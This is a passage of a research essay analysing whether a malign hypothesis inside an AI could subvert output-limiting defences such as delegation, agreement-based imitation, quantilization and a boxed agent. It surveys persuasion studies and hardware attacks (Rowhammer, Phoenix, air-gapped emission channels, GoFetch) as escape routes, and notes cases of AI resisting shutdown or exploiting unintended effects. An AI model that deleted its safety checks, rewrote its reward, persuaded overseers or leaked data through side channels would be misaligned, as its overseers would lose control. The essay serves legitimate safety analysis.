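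In her review, Kosoy questions whether the agents have to be simulated. A sufficiently capable AI could estimate in general terms which civilisations arise in simple universes and what they would want, then act on the conclusion that it is probably in one of their simulations. She thinks three conditions are enough for the attack: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses stated in terms of the AI's own actions and observations, and enough reasoning power to work this out. Any powerful system needs to prefer simple explanations, so she expects the problem to extend to speed priors and neural networks. She also thinks it would be dangerous to rely on an AI lacking the necessary reasoning power, and that a robust defence probably has to stop stating hypotheses in terms of the AI's own actions and observations.

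One reader objected that an abstract argument about simulators would not persuade someone to stab a family member, because people's concrete attachments are stronger and they remain very doubtful of such arguments. The response was that a Cartesian reasoner would find the malign hypotheses astronomically more likely, so ordinary doubt would not be enough. That response depends on Kosoy's second condition. Nobody in this debate offers a measurement showing that training gives a network hypotheses of that form, so the extension to neural networks is more speculative than the original argument.

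David Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that a more general argument works without the universal prior. A modest version of the attack doesn't need simulated universes either. The agent trained in mazes with red doors earned the same score whether it aimed for doors or for red things, just as the odds of M and H stayed the same for 1,000 rounds. When the scores are equal, only the search procedure's built-in biases determine which of the two goals the agent learns.

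### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

The argument also assumes that an output can look harmless and still have a large effect. Two recent lines of research are relevant to this assumption, although neither involved a daemon.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported what they called "subliminal learning". They instructed one language model, the teacher, to be obsessed with a particular animal, such as the cat, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes named the same one.

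In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment to find out when it works. They used 10,000 number sequences per dataset and discarded any output that contained anything other than correctly formatted numbers. They asked each student 50 questions, 100 times each, and counted how often the animal appeared in the answers. The rate for wolves in the open model Qwen rose from 8.9% before training to 50.4% in the best case with its standard instructions.

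The effect depended heavily on the training method. LoRA, a common method, adapts a model with less computation by leaving its original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. A number called the rank sets how complex the addition can be. The 50.4% result came at rank 32, while rank 2 gave 1.0% and rank 512 gave 10.3%. Retraining all the weights instead made the effect disappear. The effect also did not appear in Llama 3.1, another open model.

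Whether the preference appeared also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In one test, Nief and colleagues trained Qwen with instructions that called it ChatGPT. When they questioned it under the same instructions, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers, but when the instructions called it Qwen, it did so in only 0.9%. Someone who tested the model only under the Qwen instructions would have missed the preference.

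Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and an unreliable way to pass on behaviour, but their evidence comes from open models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trains these for customers, so nobody outside the company can check whether the same explanation holds there. The researchers gave the teacher its obsession, and the trait passed on as a by-product of training, so the experiments don't show a model choosing to send a message. A filter that allowed only numbers did not remove the trait, which is the relevant finding for a daemon.

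### Persuasion in ordinary conversation

The strength of persuasive text is easier to measure. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated the proposal again. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something non-political.

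Ordinary online workers moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved them by 8.3. The AI systems beat every group, by 4.6 to 8.2 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and stood to win up to £1,000. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the AI's lead over them from 6.0 points to 4.1, measured within each experiment.

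The AI seems to have won because it wrote much more. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was closely correlated with how persuasive the conversation was, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. How much they thought a partner had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05).

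The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

After 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers found no lasting effect on a new decision to give. The participants had also volunteered for online studies and were talking to strangers, for a median of 14 minutes in the first experiment. People who supervise an AI at work might be more careful, or might trust it more because they use it every day.

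The AI systems in these experiments argued for positions the researchers assigned, so the results are evidence about persuasive ability but not about hidden goals. The fading of the persuasive effect matters less for the attack in Christiano's argument than it would for an election campaign, because a daemon that needed one person to approve one request would only have to keep that person persuaded until they approved it.

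## Defences that put limits on outputs

Delegative reinforcement learning, agreement among models and quantilization all compare what the AI plans to do with what a trusted person might have done, to limit the harm a single output can do. Their guarantees depend on that person, the hypotheses the AI considers, and the software model.

### Asking an adviser before an unfamiliar action

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proved a regret bound for worlds that contain traps by letting the agent ask for help. Each round, the agent either acts itself or delegates the choice to an adviser, normally a human. An action has the same effect on the world whether the agent or the adviser takes it, and the agent sees both the adviser's choice and the result.

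The adviser must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state of the world must take the best long-term action with a probability above some fixed number ε. The second condition is easy to meet. If every action is safe, even an adviser who chooses at random meets both conditions, so the agent can become much better than its adviser.

The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses. Each one describes both how the world responds to actions and how the adviser behaves. The algorithm has three steps:

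1. At the start of each interval of T rounds, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities, and adopts the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
2. Before each action, the agent checks every hypothesis it still holds. If any of them gives the adviser no chance of taking that action in the current state, the agent delegates.
3. After each round, the agent updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule and discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

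Step 2 keeps the agent out of traps as long as the true hypothesis is still on the list, because the planned action is then one the adviser might have taken, and the adviser never enters a trap. Step 3 lets the agent take small risks, because otherwise a very improbable hypothesis could keep forcing it to delegate. This creates a chance of at most η(N − 1) that the agent discards the true hypothesis.

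The method solves the earlier puzzle of two environments, where action A is safe and B is ruinous in one, and the reverse holds in the other. By delegating once, the agent avoids an expected loss of half the available points. If the agent draws the first hypothesis, it plans to take A. Under the second hypothesis the adviser would never take A, so the agent delegates. When the adviser takes A, the probability of the second hypothesis drops to zero, and the agent takes A on its own after that.

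Delegation becomes rare because the agent learns something each time it delegates. It delegates when its hypotheses give different predictions about the adviser, so the adviser's choice provides information at least proportional to ηε. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most a constant times ln N / (ηε).

The final limits on regret and delegations depend on how far ahead the agent looks. Kosoy multiplies the value of rewards by γ for each round of delay, so roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) rounds matter. With suitable choices of η and T, regret on a scale from 0 to 1 is at most a constant times (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the limit on delegations grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the agent looks 10,000 times further ahead, the limit on regret falls to a tenth and the limit on delegations rises tenfold. The number of hypotheses, N, matters more, because both limits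 grow at least as fast as N^(3/2). A list of all the million or so 20-bit programs would introduce a factor of about a billion. The theorem also requires a finite number of states and actions, and an agent that can see which state it is in.

Suppose that M, the malign hypothesis from the earlier example, has a lead of 1,024 to 1 over the honest hypothesis H, and that M favours a disastrous action in round 1,001. Under H, the adviser would never take that action, so as long as H is on the list, the agent delegates and the adviser does something safe. But H has a probability of just under 0.1%, so the agent would already have discarded it if η were 1%. Kosoy's theorem avoids such a lead at the start by weighting all hypotheses equally, but a version with a simplicity prior would need a very low threshold. Lowering η from 1% to 0.01% multiplies the limit of ln N / (ηε) by 100 and takes up more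 of the adviser's time.

M could also waste the adviser's time by ruling out the adviser's most ordinary actions, but only briefly, because M would drop out the next time the adviser took one of those actions.

The condition on the adviser is harder to defend. It must hold in every state, including those the AI's own messages bring about, and AI systems have already out-argued champion debaters. If a message could persuade the adviser to take a disastrous action, the theorem would apply only if sending that message counted as entering a trap, which the adviser would never do.

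An attack on the machine could defeat the method without any such message. A real computer keeps the list of hypotheses in memory, and a daemon that could write to that memory could delete H or remove the check in step 2. The regret bound would then no longer apply. The check also exposes the machine to attack, because the computer must compute M's predictions before it can overrule them. A daemon inside M therefore runs even if the agent never takes an action M favours.

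### Acting only where the leading models agree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a system that tries to imitate a human demonstrator and has no reward to maximise. It acts in a world that never restarts, and it can ask the demonstrator to take over at any step. It keeps a list of models of the demonstrator and updates their probabilities whenever the demonstrator acts.

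At each step, the system ranks the models by probability and keeps a leading group. A model belongs to the group if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it. For each possible action, the system finds the lowest probability that any model in the group gives to that action, and takes the action with that probability. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator.

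Suppose the leading group consists of M and H, and each predicts whether the demonstrator will answer a question with 0 or 1. M assigns 99% probability to 1, and H assigns 99% to 0. For each answer, the lower of the two models' probabilities is 1%, so the system gives each answer 1% of the time without asking the demonstrator, and asks the other 98% of the time. If both models had assigned 99% to 0, the system would never have asked.

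The system takes a minimum instead of a weighted average, so M's ten-bit lead makes no difference unless it pushes H out of the leading group. H's weight is 1 in 1,025, so an α of 0.001 would exclude it and an α of 0.0001 would keep it. The attempted attack uses one answer from the demonstrator, and when that answer is 0, M's odds against H fall by a factor of 99.

This works well for imitation because demonstrators can always show what they would do. It is harder to apply to forecasts, because if two models disagree about what someone will say after a year in a sealed room, nobody can check today which one is right.

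Cohen and colleagues proved that the true model stays in the leading group for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true model's initial weight. If α is a thousandth of w, that probability is at least 99.9%. But the designers don't know which model is true, so they have to estimate w, and the paper gives no general method for estimating it.

A small α makes the system safer but raises the limit on how often it asks. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then the expected value of the sum over all steps satisfies

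E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

With two actions, w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, the right-hand side is about 4.8 × 10¹⁹. No term in the sum can exceed 1, so the theorem would allow the system to ask at every step for the first 48 billion billion steps. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α "unfortunate" and don't know whether a better proof could reduce it. They suggest letting the demonstrator act alone at first, which raises the true model's weight if many of its rivals make early mistakes, but a malign hypothesis that behaved perfectly during this period would keep its lead over the true model.

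Their simulation needed far less human time. In it, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, choosing features such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. A client who notices that the recommendations don't match their tastes will leave. The imitator started with about half a million models of the travel agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. About five steps in eight required no recommendation, so the human made roughly 4% of the recommendations. The models differed only in how they described the clients' tastes, so the simulation measured how much human time the system needed but did not test it against a model that behaves well and then turns harmful.

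The main safety theorem limits how likely a bad event can be with the imitator in charge if the event would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, provided the true model stays in the leading group. This limit shrinks towards zero as the demonstrator's probability does, but extremely slowly. With the numbers above, even for a single step, the limit is greater than 1, and so rules nothing out, unless the demonstrator's probability is less than 1 divided by a number more than a million digits long. The theorem proves that this kind of protection is possible in principle, but relying on it would require a much tighter bound.

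The theorem also requires the true model to be on the list. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is often unrealistic, because a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly. The world must also respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it, and physical side effects can break this condition. A computer that chooses an answer may do different calculations from one that passes on a human's answer, and so give off different heat or radio signals. If those signals can do harm, the effects of an answer can depend on who chose it.

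### Choosing at random from the best plans

Both of these methods rely on a person who almost never causes a disaster. Byrnes illustrates the danger with an adviser who plays one round of Russian roulette and survives. An agent that is allowed to do anything the adviser might do could then play round after round. Quantilization, which the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proposed, allows for a person who is usually but not always safe.

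A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution of plans, such as everything a particular person might do in the next hour, weighted by how likely each action is. It ranks the plans by how good it expects them to be, keeps the best fraction q, and draws one at random. In Byrnes's example, an optimizer takes the best of 1,000 plans, while a quantilizer draws from the best 100, so q is 1/10.

Let B(a) be the original probability of plan a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. Discarding the other plans can raise the probability of a remaining plan by a factor of at most 1/q. So for any cost c(a) that is never negative,

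Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (B(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) Σ B(a)c(a).

The expected cost is at most 1/q times what it would have been if the quantilizer had drawn from the original distribution.

This calculation holds however the system ranks the plans. Suppose M controls the ranking completely, and 10 of the 1,000 equally likely plans are disastrous. An optimizer would choose whichever disastrous plan M ranked first. A quantilizer chooses at random from the top 100, so M can raise the chance of disaster from 1% to at most 10%, by putting all 10 disastrous plans in that group.

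Byrnes also describes a simple version in which the AI draws five plans from its model of the user and carries out the one it rates highest. If the user would have a 1% chance of falling into a trap in the next hour, the AI's chance is at most 5%, because it can choose a disastrous plan only if at least one of the five is disastrous. In the other 95% or more of cases, it probably does much better than the user would have.

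The same limit applies to good plans. If the user would think of a brilliant plan one time in a million, drawing five plans raises the chance of finding it to at most five in a million. A smaller q would make good plans easier to find, but it would also weaken the protection against bad ones. With q = 1/100, the limit on a 1% risk becomes 100%, so it no longer rules anything out.

Risk also grows with repetition. A person with a 1% risk each hour has a risk of about 10% over ten hours, and a person with a 5% risk each hour has a risk of about 40%. One reader of Byrnes's explanation warned that a system that quantilizes repeatedly might turn into a misaligned planner that achieves its own purposes through a series of human-like steps.

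In 2021, Kosoy proposed a design that combines quantilization with delegation to deal with this. The user regularly reports how likely they are to have succeeded, failed or still be working after various lengths of time. The AI learns how the user behaves and how the user's later reports change after different actions. It takes over for a short period only if it can show that this makes the user more likely to succeed in the end. Kosoy calls this the Hippocratic principle, which says that the AI should not make things worse, judged by the user's own beliefs, than if the user had carried on alone.

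The user's estimates of short-term danger therefore have to be accurate. If a user reports a 1% risk that is really 20%, the chance that at least one of five drawn plans is disastrous could rise to about 67%. The AI's model of the user also has to be accurate, because the bound compares the AI with the distribution it actually draws from. If M supplied that model, every plan in the distribution could be disastrous. A quantilizer that learns from a person would therefore also need protection against malign hypotheses while it learns its model of that person, perhaps by the agreement method.

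On a real machine, the bound also requires the draw to be random. A daemon that could set the computer's random numbers could pick the worst available plan every time. The cost c(a) covers only the effects of carrying out a plan, not any harm the computer does while ranking the plans. However, Kosoy has suggested quantilizing the programs an agent runs as well.

### Whether anyone can prove such bounds for a capable learner

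Byrnes agrees that Kosoy's 2021 design would be safe if its predictions were accurate and something else dealt with the unintended channels. He doubts that anyone could prove that a highly capable system makes accurate predictions. If the user is writing a blog post and is about to type a new idea, the AI must already have had that idea and worked through its consequences to judge better than the user where it will lead.

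Byrnes thinks a system that only adjusts the probabilities of listed hypotheses will never get that far. To do so, a system would have to learn to invent concepts and choose which lines of thought to pursue, much as a player learns to win a video game. He thinks this requires reinforcement learning on the system's own thoughts, which he considers dangerous by default. A system with the goal of understanding a subject has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't learn once it is off.

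Byrnes therefore expects attempts to prove regret bounds for such learners to fail until the proofs deal directly with the goals that form inside them, which existing proofs in learning theory never do. In Kosoy's approach, a regret bound rules out an AI that seizes its own off-switch because seizing it would lead to a bad score. Byrnes finds this suspiciously easy. Whenever he considers an algorithm that could plausibly reach human-level intelligence, he concludes that it would be very hard to prove that people could still correct it.

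Kosoy replied with an analogy to cryptography. A cryptographer can prove that a protocol is secure if a certain mathematical problem is hard. The proof covers every attack the model allows, so the cryptographer doesn't have to list them. Such a proof takes a great deal of work and still depends on unproved assumptions, though experts have high confidence in them. She expects safe protocols for AI to take similar effort. She also denied that her approach assumes one particular kind of algorithm, since many kinds could meet a regret bound. She thinks deep reinforcement learning meets some such bound, but that researchers don't yet understand it well enough to say which. She agreed that learning how to think matters and said she was trying to formalise it.

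The analogy answers the complaint that a safety proof should discuss each way an AI could go wrong, and answers it well. But it doesn't show whether anyone can prove a useful bound for a learner as capable as the one Byrnes has in mind. Kosoy's 2019 theorem covers a finite list of hypotheses, and the agreement method assumes that the true model is on its list. Neither theorem applies to a neural network trained by gradient descent. Byrnes, however, calls his prediction about future proofs a hunch and gives no argument that a general bound is impossible. His objections all concern the permitted channel, which he considers the harder problem.

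### An agent in a sealed room

Another approach is to give the agent no reason to influence the outside world. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text on a screen, types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1.

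The agent tries to maximise only the reward for the current episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn nothing. The agent's messages can affect the outside world only once the operator has left, and by then the episode's rewards are final, so the agent would gain nothing by taking over the world. To learn safely, it sometimes lets a second person, the mentor, choose its actions for a whole episode, though it does this less and less often. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the long run the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. Like AIXI, it would need far too much computation to build.

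The argument about incentives has a gap, because the computer stores the rewards in memory that something could later change. The agent's reward could be either the number the operator gives or the number in the computer's memory, and if nobody has ever altered the memory, both hypotheses fit the evidence equally well. Under the second hypothesis, the agent might gain by tricking the operator into starting something outside that would eventually change the stored number.

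Cohen and colleagues respond with a prior that penalises hypotheses for the memory they use during an episode, but not between episodes. Each extra memory cell multiplies a hypothesis's weight by a number β between 0 and 1. The true hypothesis can leave its model of the outside world frozen until the door opens and update it afterwards. A hypothesis in which the agent's current messages affect its current rewards through the outside world has to model that world during the episode, which should take more memory. If β were 1/2, ten extra cells would cut a hypothesis's weight by a factor of 1,024, enough to cancel M's lead.

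Under the theorem, the probability that the agent eventually uses only hypotheses without this dangerous dependence approaches 1 as β approaches zero. The theorem assumes that any dangerous hypothesis with accurate enough predictions needs more memory than the true one. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) looked for evidence of this by comparing neural networks that did well on ten simulated control tasks. Larger tasks generally used larger networks, but two walking tasks of the same size used networks with 400 and 1,600 units in their widest layer, so task size was not the only factor. They describe this evidence as preliminary. Their 2021 version also counts the number of internal states in a hypothesis's program as memory, because doubling that number is as useful as adding one cell.

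The memory requirement may not hold for M. The civilisation inside M could do most of its thinking between episodes, when memory use is not counted, and store only a short plan for the episode. BoMAI also acts only on its most probable hypothesis, so M would completely control BoMAI's choices while M ranked first. The theorem's guarantee holds only "eventually", which allows any finite number of bad episodes and puts no limit on the harm they do. Cohen and colleagues argue only informally that the early period is safe. They expect the agent to learn that opening the door ends its rewards long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

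The operator can also cause harm by acting on the agent's answers after leaving the room. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has a reason to give convincing answers even if they are wrong. They don't consider this dangerous, because people could discover a faulty answer later and ask the agent to criticise its next one. They also point out that the operator could defeat any blackmail threat by doing nothing after leaving. These replies assume that the agent doesn't care what happens outside the room. A daemon that did care could use a persuasive answer to get the operator to act for it.

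The physical barrier also has to hold. Cohen and colleagues propose a room that blocks every known way for information to travel, and a computer with no outside connection and a formally verified operating system (one mathematically proved to match its specification). If a signal got through the wall during an episode, the agent might be able to arrange for someone outside to force the operator to give it a high reward before the episode ended. The agent would then have a reason to seek influence over the outside world. Both papers also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer, and note that all results in computer science rely on this assumption. A daemon that rewrote the stored reward from inside the machine would violate it even with the door shut.

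## Attacks through hardware faults and physical side effects

The guarantees for delegation, agreement and quantilization all assume a computer that only turns inputs into outputs. Real hardware has many other effects, and optimisation can use them even if nobody intends this. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which a search procedure designed electronic circuits and tested each one on physical components.

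### Circuits that used physics outside the model

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described an early experiment of this kind in 1996, in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. He used a reconfigurable chip, a grid of cells that can each perform a different logical function and pass signals to their neighbours. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally include a clock or another timing component, but Thompson provided none and limited the circuit to 100 cells. Each cell reacts in a few billionths of a second. A cycle of the tones lasts about 100,000 times as long, and many people thought the task was impossible.

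A string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell did and where its signals went. Thompson's program began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one into the chip, fed it ten tones, and scored it by the difference between its average outputs at the two frequencies. It then bred 50 new strings, mostly from the higher scorers, with a few random changes. The output looked perfect after about 4,100 generations. The full search ran for 5,000 generations and took two to three weeks, with about 250,000 tests on the real chip.

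To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held cells at constant values and checked whether the circuit still worked. It needed only 32 of them. Some of the 32 had no connected path to the output, but holding them constant still made the circuit perform worse. In one case performance dropped severely, even though the cell's output wasn't connected to anything. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing current in one part disturbs another nearby.

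The circuit also depended on the particular piece of silicon. When Thompson loaded the best design into a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. The two regions are designed to be identical, so the circuit failed a small version of the substitution test. It also made mistakes when the chip was warmer or colder than it had been during the search.

In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported an even stranger result in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. Their search connected ten transistors through a board of programmable switches to try to make a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. They left out capacitors, which normally set the timing. Because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates, the scoring rule also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get the search started.

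Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating properly. They had apparently become radio receivers that amplified signals from nearby PCs, and these signals stayed steady long enough to pass the 2-millisecond test. Metal tracks on the circuit board acted as the aerial.

Bird and Layzell found other dependencies that nobody had planned. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite high-quality power supplies and extensive filtering of the mains. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope that measured them as part of their wiring, and they failed without it. The researchers also simulated the oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected in the real ones, but the simulated circuits did not oscillate. A search on real hardware can use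 any effect that changes the score, including effects that a simulation omits because nobody thought of them.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases, including the radio, from the work of over 100 researchers. In another case, a neural network learned to control the magnetic coils of an experimental fusion reactor. It surprised the physicists by keeping the plasma stable, but it used coils intended for a different purpose and put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again, and the team retrained the network without access to those coils. Damage to the reactor would have counted as Cartesian, because the network sent its commands through permitted outputs. The designers had overlooked what the coils could do to the reactor, which is a mistake about the world rather than the computer.

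The collection also includes a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The seekers learned to "surf" on boxes, and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the walls, because the simulator's physics allowed both.

None of these systems intended to attack anything. The circuits had no goals and no model of their designers, and they mostly picked up influences from their surroundings rather than sending any out. The experiments show that a search can find and use an unmodelled physical effect if the effect raises the score. They don't establish whether a process inside a neural network could use one deliberately, which depends on how the hardware fails and what the process can control.

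### Emissions that carry information

Hähnel lists several physical effects of a computation that an observer could measure, including how long an operation takes, how much power it uses, the heat and radio waves it gives off, and data that stay in memory longer than expected. Each can carry information if it varies with the data.

The evolved radio shows that ordinary PCs emit signals strong enough for a few transistors to pick up. A program can also encode a message in these emissions by varying how it uses the computer's memory. In *RAMBO*, Mordechai Guri (2024) reported sending up to 1,000 bits per second this way from a computer with no network connection, and reaching about 7 metres at lower speeds. At 1,000 bits per second, sending a 256-bit encryption key takes about a quarter of a second, while sending 100 gigabytes of neural-network weights would take about 25 years, so the method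 is far more useful for leaking a password than for copying a large AI system. Guri's demonstration also needed a program written for the purpose and a receiver nearby.

The usual remedy is to shield the machine by enclosing it in metal, which weakens a radio signal but does not eliminate it. For a very weak signal in background noise, the highest reliable data rate is roughly proportional to the power that reaches the receiver. If the limit for such a signal were 1,000 bits per second without a shield, a shield that cut the power by a factor of a million would reduce it to about one bit every 17 minutes. A 100-bit password would then take about 28 hours to send, which illustrates Lampson's point that even a small effect can eventually carry a message.

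Shielding against radio also leaves the machine's other connections in place, including the power cable, which still carries small changes in current. The soldering iron affected Bird and Layzell's circuits through the mains despite the filters, although that influence travelled into the circuits and a daemon's message would have to travel out. Any useful AI also needs a connection to send its answers, and a shield does not change when those answers arrive.

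Physical separation helps by keeping receivers far from the machine and removing other programs that could measure it from inside. It doesn't protect against a receiver that people unknowingly bring close, such as a phone infected with malicious software.

### Memory cells that disturb their neighbours

A computer's main memory, called DRAM, stores each bit as electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks away, so the machine must refresh it regularly, at least every 64 milliseconds in the widely used DDR3 type. The cells sit in rows, and the computer switches on a whole row to read any part of it. Manufacturers have packed the rows so closely that repeatedly switching one row on and off can make cells in nearby rows lose charge faster. If a cell loses too much before its next refresh, its bit changes, for example from 1 to 0. This fault is called Rowhammer.

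In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014), Kim, Daly and colleagues found this fault in 110 of 129 memory modules from three major manufacturers, including all those they tested from 2012 and 2013. In the worst case, 139,000 accesses were enough to cause an error. They also ran a program with no special privileges on computers with four kinds of processor. It caused between 59 and about 23,000 errors in a single 2-gigabyte module, depending on the processor, while a control program with a different pattern of reads caused none. They could not establish the exact mechanism, but one of their candidates was electromagnetic coupling, which Thompson had also suspected in his circuit.

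Software normally relies on two guarantees from memory, that reading changes no data and that writing changes only the data at the chosen address. Rowhammer violates both, so a program can use it to corrupt neighbouring memory, the last of the five cases discussed earlier. Mutlu and Kim, in *RowHammer*, describe it as perhaps the first circuit fault to create a practical and widespread security problem. They also note that the same bits flip consistently, which makes the fault much more useful to an attacker than random errors.

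Newer memory has built-in protection that refreshes rows at risk from heavy use nearby. Researchers at ETH Zürich and Google bypassed it in 2025 with an attack called Phoenix. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) found that the protection in DDR5 memory has considerably fewer blind spots than that in its predecessor, DDR4. The blind spots are also spread over many refresh intervals, so an attack has to stay precisely in step with the refreshes for a long time. Phoenix does this by correcting its timing when it falls out of step.

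According to SecurityWeek, Phoenix worked on 15 devices made by SK Hynix, the largest DRAM manufacturer, and gained full control of a computer in under two minutes. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* calls it the first Rowhammer attack to gain higher privileges on a standard DDR5 desktop. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities*, the tests used only one AMD platform and one company's memory. The tests show that the newer protection can fail, but not how often it would fail on other machines.

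According to SecurityWeek, a University of Toronto group showed in 2025 that Rowhammer attacks are practical against the memory of graphics processors, the chips that run most large neural networks. The group's paper, *GPUHammer*, describes how changing a single bit in a neural network's weights could reduce its accuracy at recognising images from about 80% to below 1%. This shows that a memory fault can make a network calculate a very different function. It doesn't show that a daemon could use Rowhammer to rewrite an AI's goals, because ruining a network is much easier than giving it a chosen new behaviour.

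One remedy is error correction, which stores extra bits so that the memory can detect and repair errors. A common type repairs one wrong bit in each block of data and detects two, but it may miss or miscorrect three or more. DDR5 chips have built-in error correction, but according to an ETH Zürich statement in The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025), it did not stop the Phoenix attack.

Another remedy is to refresh the memory more often. The modules that Kim and colleagues tested could switch a row on about every 50 nanoseconds, or 1.28 million times between refreshes. To keep the count below 139,000, the machine would have to refresh every row more than nine times as often. Refreshing takes time away from ordinary work, and chips that fail after fewer accesses would need refreshing even more often.

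Kim and colleagues proposed a cheaper method. Each time the computer switches on a row, it refreshes the neighbouring rows with a small probability p. The chance that a neighbour gets no refresh during n accesses is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 0.1% and n is 139,000, this probability is about 1 in 10⁶⁰. If a more sensitive chip failed after 5,000 accesses, the probability would be about 0.7%, which is far too high for a memory that handles many such runs every minute. The method therefore depends on the designers estimating the chip's sensitivity accurately. The memory controller also needs information about which rows are physically next to each other.

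Designers can also protect programs from one another by leaving unused rows between their data or by running them on different machines. But a daemon is part of the AI's program, so it may not need to cross such a gap to reach the rest of that program. For example, a hypothesis and the safety check that is supposed to overrule it could be in neighbouring rows.

### Processors that leak what the code was written to hide

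A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. In an example from Hähnel's lecture, fetching data from the fastest cache takes 4 clock cycles, while fetching it from main memory takes about 250. Two programs on the same machine may share a cache, so one can learn something about what the other has been doing by timing its own requests. The lecture also charts the traces that 20 different words left in a cache when a program processed them.

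Cryptographers defend against this with constant-time code, which performs the same steps and uses the same memory addresses whatever the secret key is. An observer who can see only timing and addresses should then learn nothing about the key. This assumes that the contents of the data don't affect the processor's behaviour in any other way.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *GoFetch*, showed that this assumption was false for Apple's M-series processors. To save time, processors predict which data a program will need next and load it into the cache early. Apple's processors also check the contents of memory, and if a value resembles an address, they may load whatever is stored at that address. The value can therefore affect the cache even if the program never uses it as an address.

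The researchers recovered secret keys from four pieces of constant-time software, including two that use methods designed to resist quantum computers. The attacks took between less than an hour and about ten hours. Each used an ordinary program running on the same machine as the target software.

The code worked as intended, but the processor's side effects leaked information. Such leaks are a particular concern for defences that use encryption to hide a computation, because these defences must also keep a key secret.

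Software can turn the feature off on Apple's M3 but not on the M1 or M2. On those processors, sensitive code can run on the slower "efficiency" cores, where the feature is inactive. This fixes the known leak, but another undocumented feature could create a new one. A more general solution is to run secret calculations on a machine with no untrusted programs, although a daemon inside the calculation would still be on that machine.

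### What a process inside a neural network would need

People designed the attacks on memory and encryption keys described above and ran them as programs written for the purpose. Like them, a daemon inside a neural network would need to control the physical pattern of operations, such as which rows of memory the machine uses and how often. It would also need to know enough about the hardware to predict what a pattern would do, and it would usually need feedback on whether an attempt had worked. Thompson's search used feedback from about 250,000 tests, and Phoenix succeeded on DDR5 because it could correct its own timing.

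A single pass through a fixed network gives a daemon very little control over memory accesses. In each layer, the machine multiplies a set of numbers by a table of weights, and the sizes of the tables largely determine which addresses it reads and in what order. A different input changes the numbers but usually not the pattern of reads. Some networks use different parts for different inputs, and a longer answer requires more passes. A daemon might influence the pattern through these choices, but this control is much coarser than choosing individual memory accesses.

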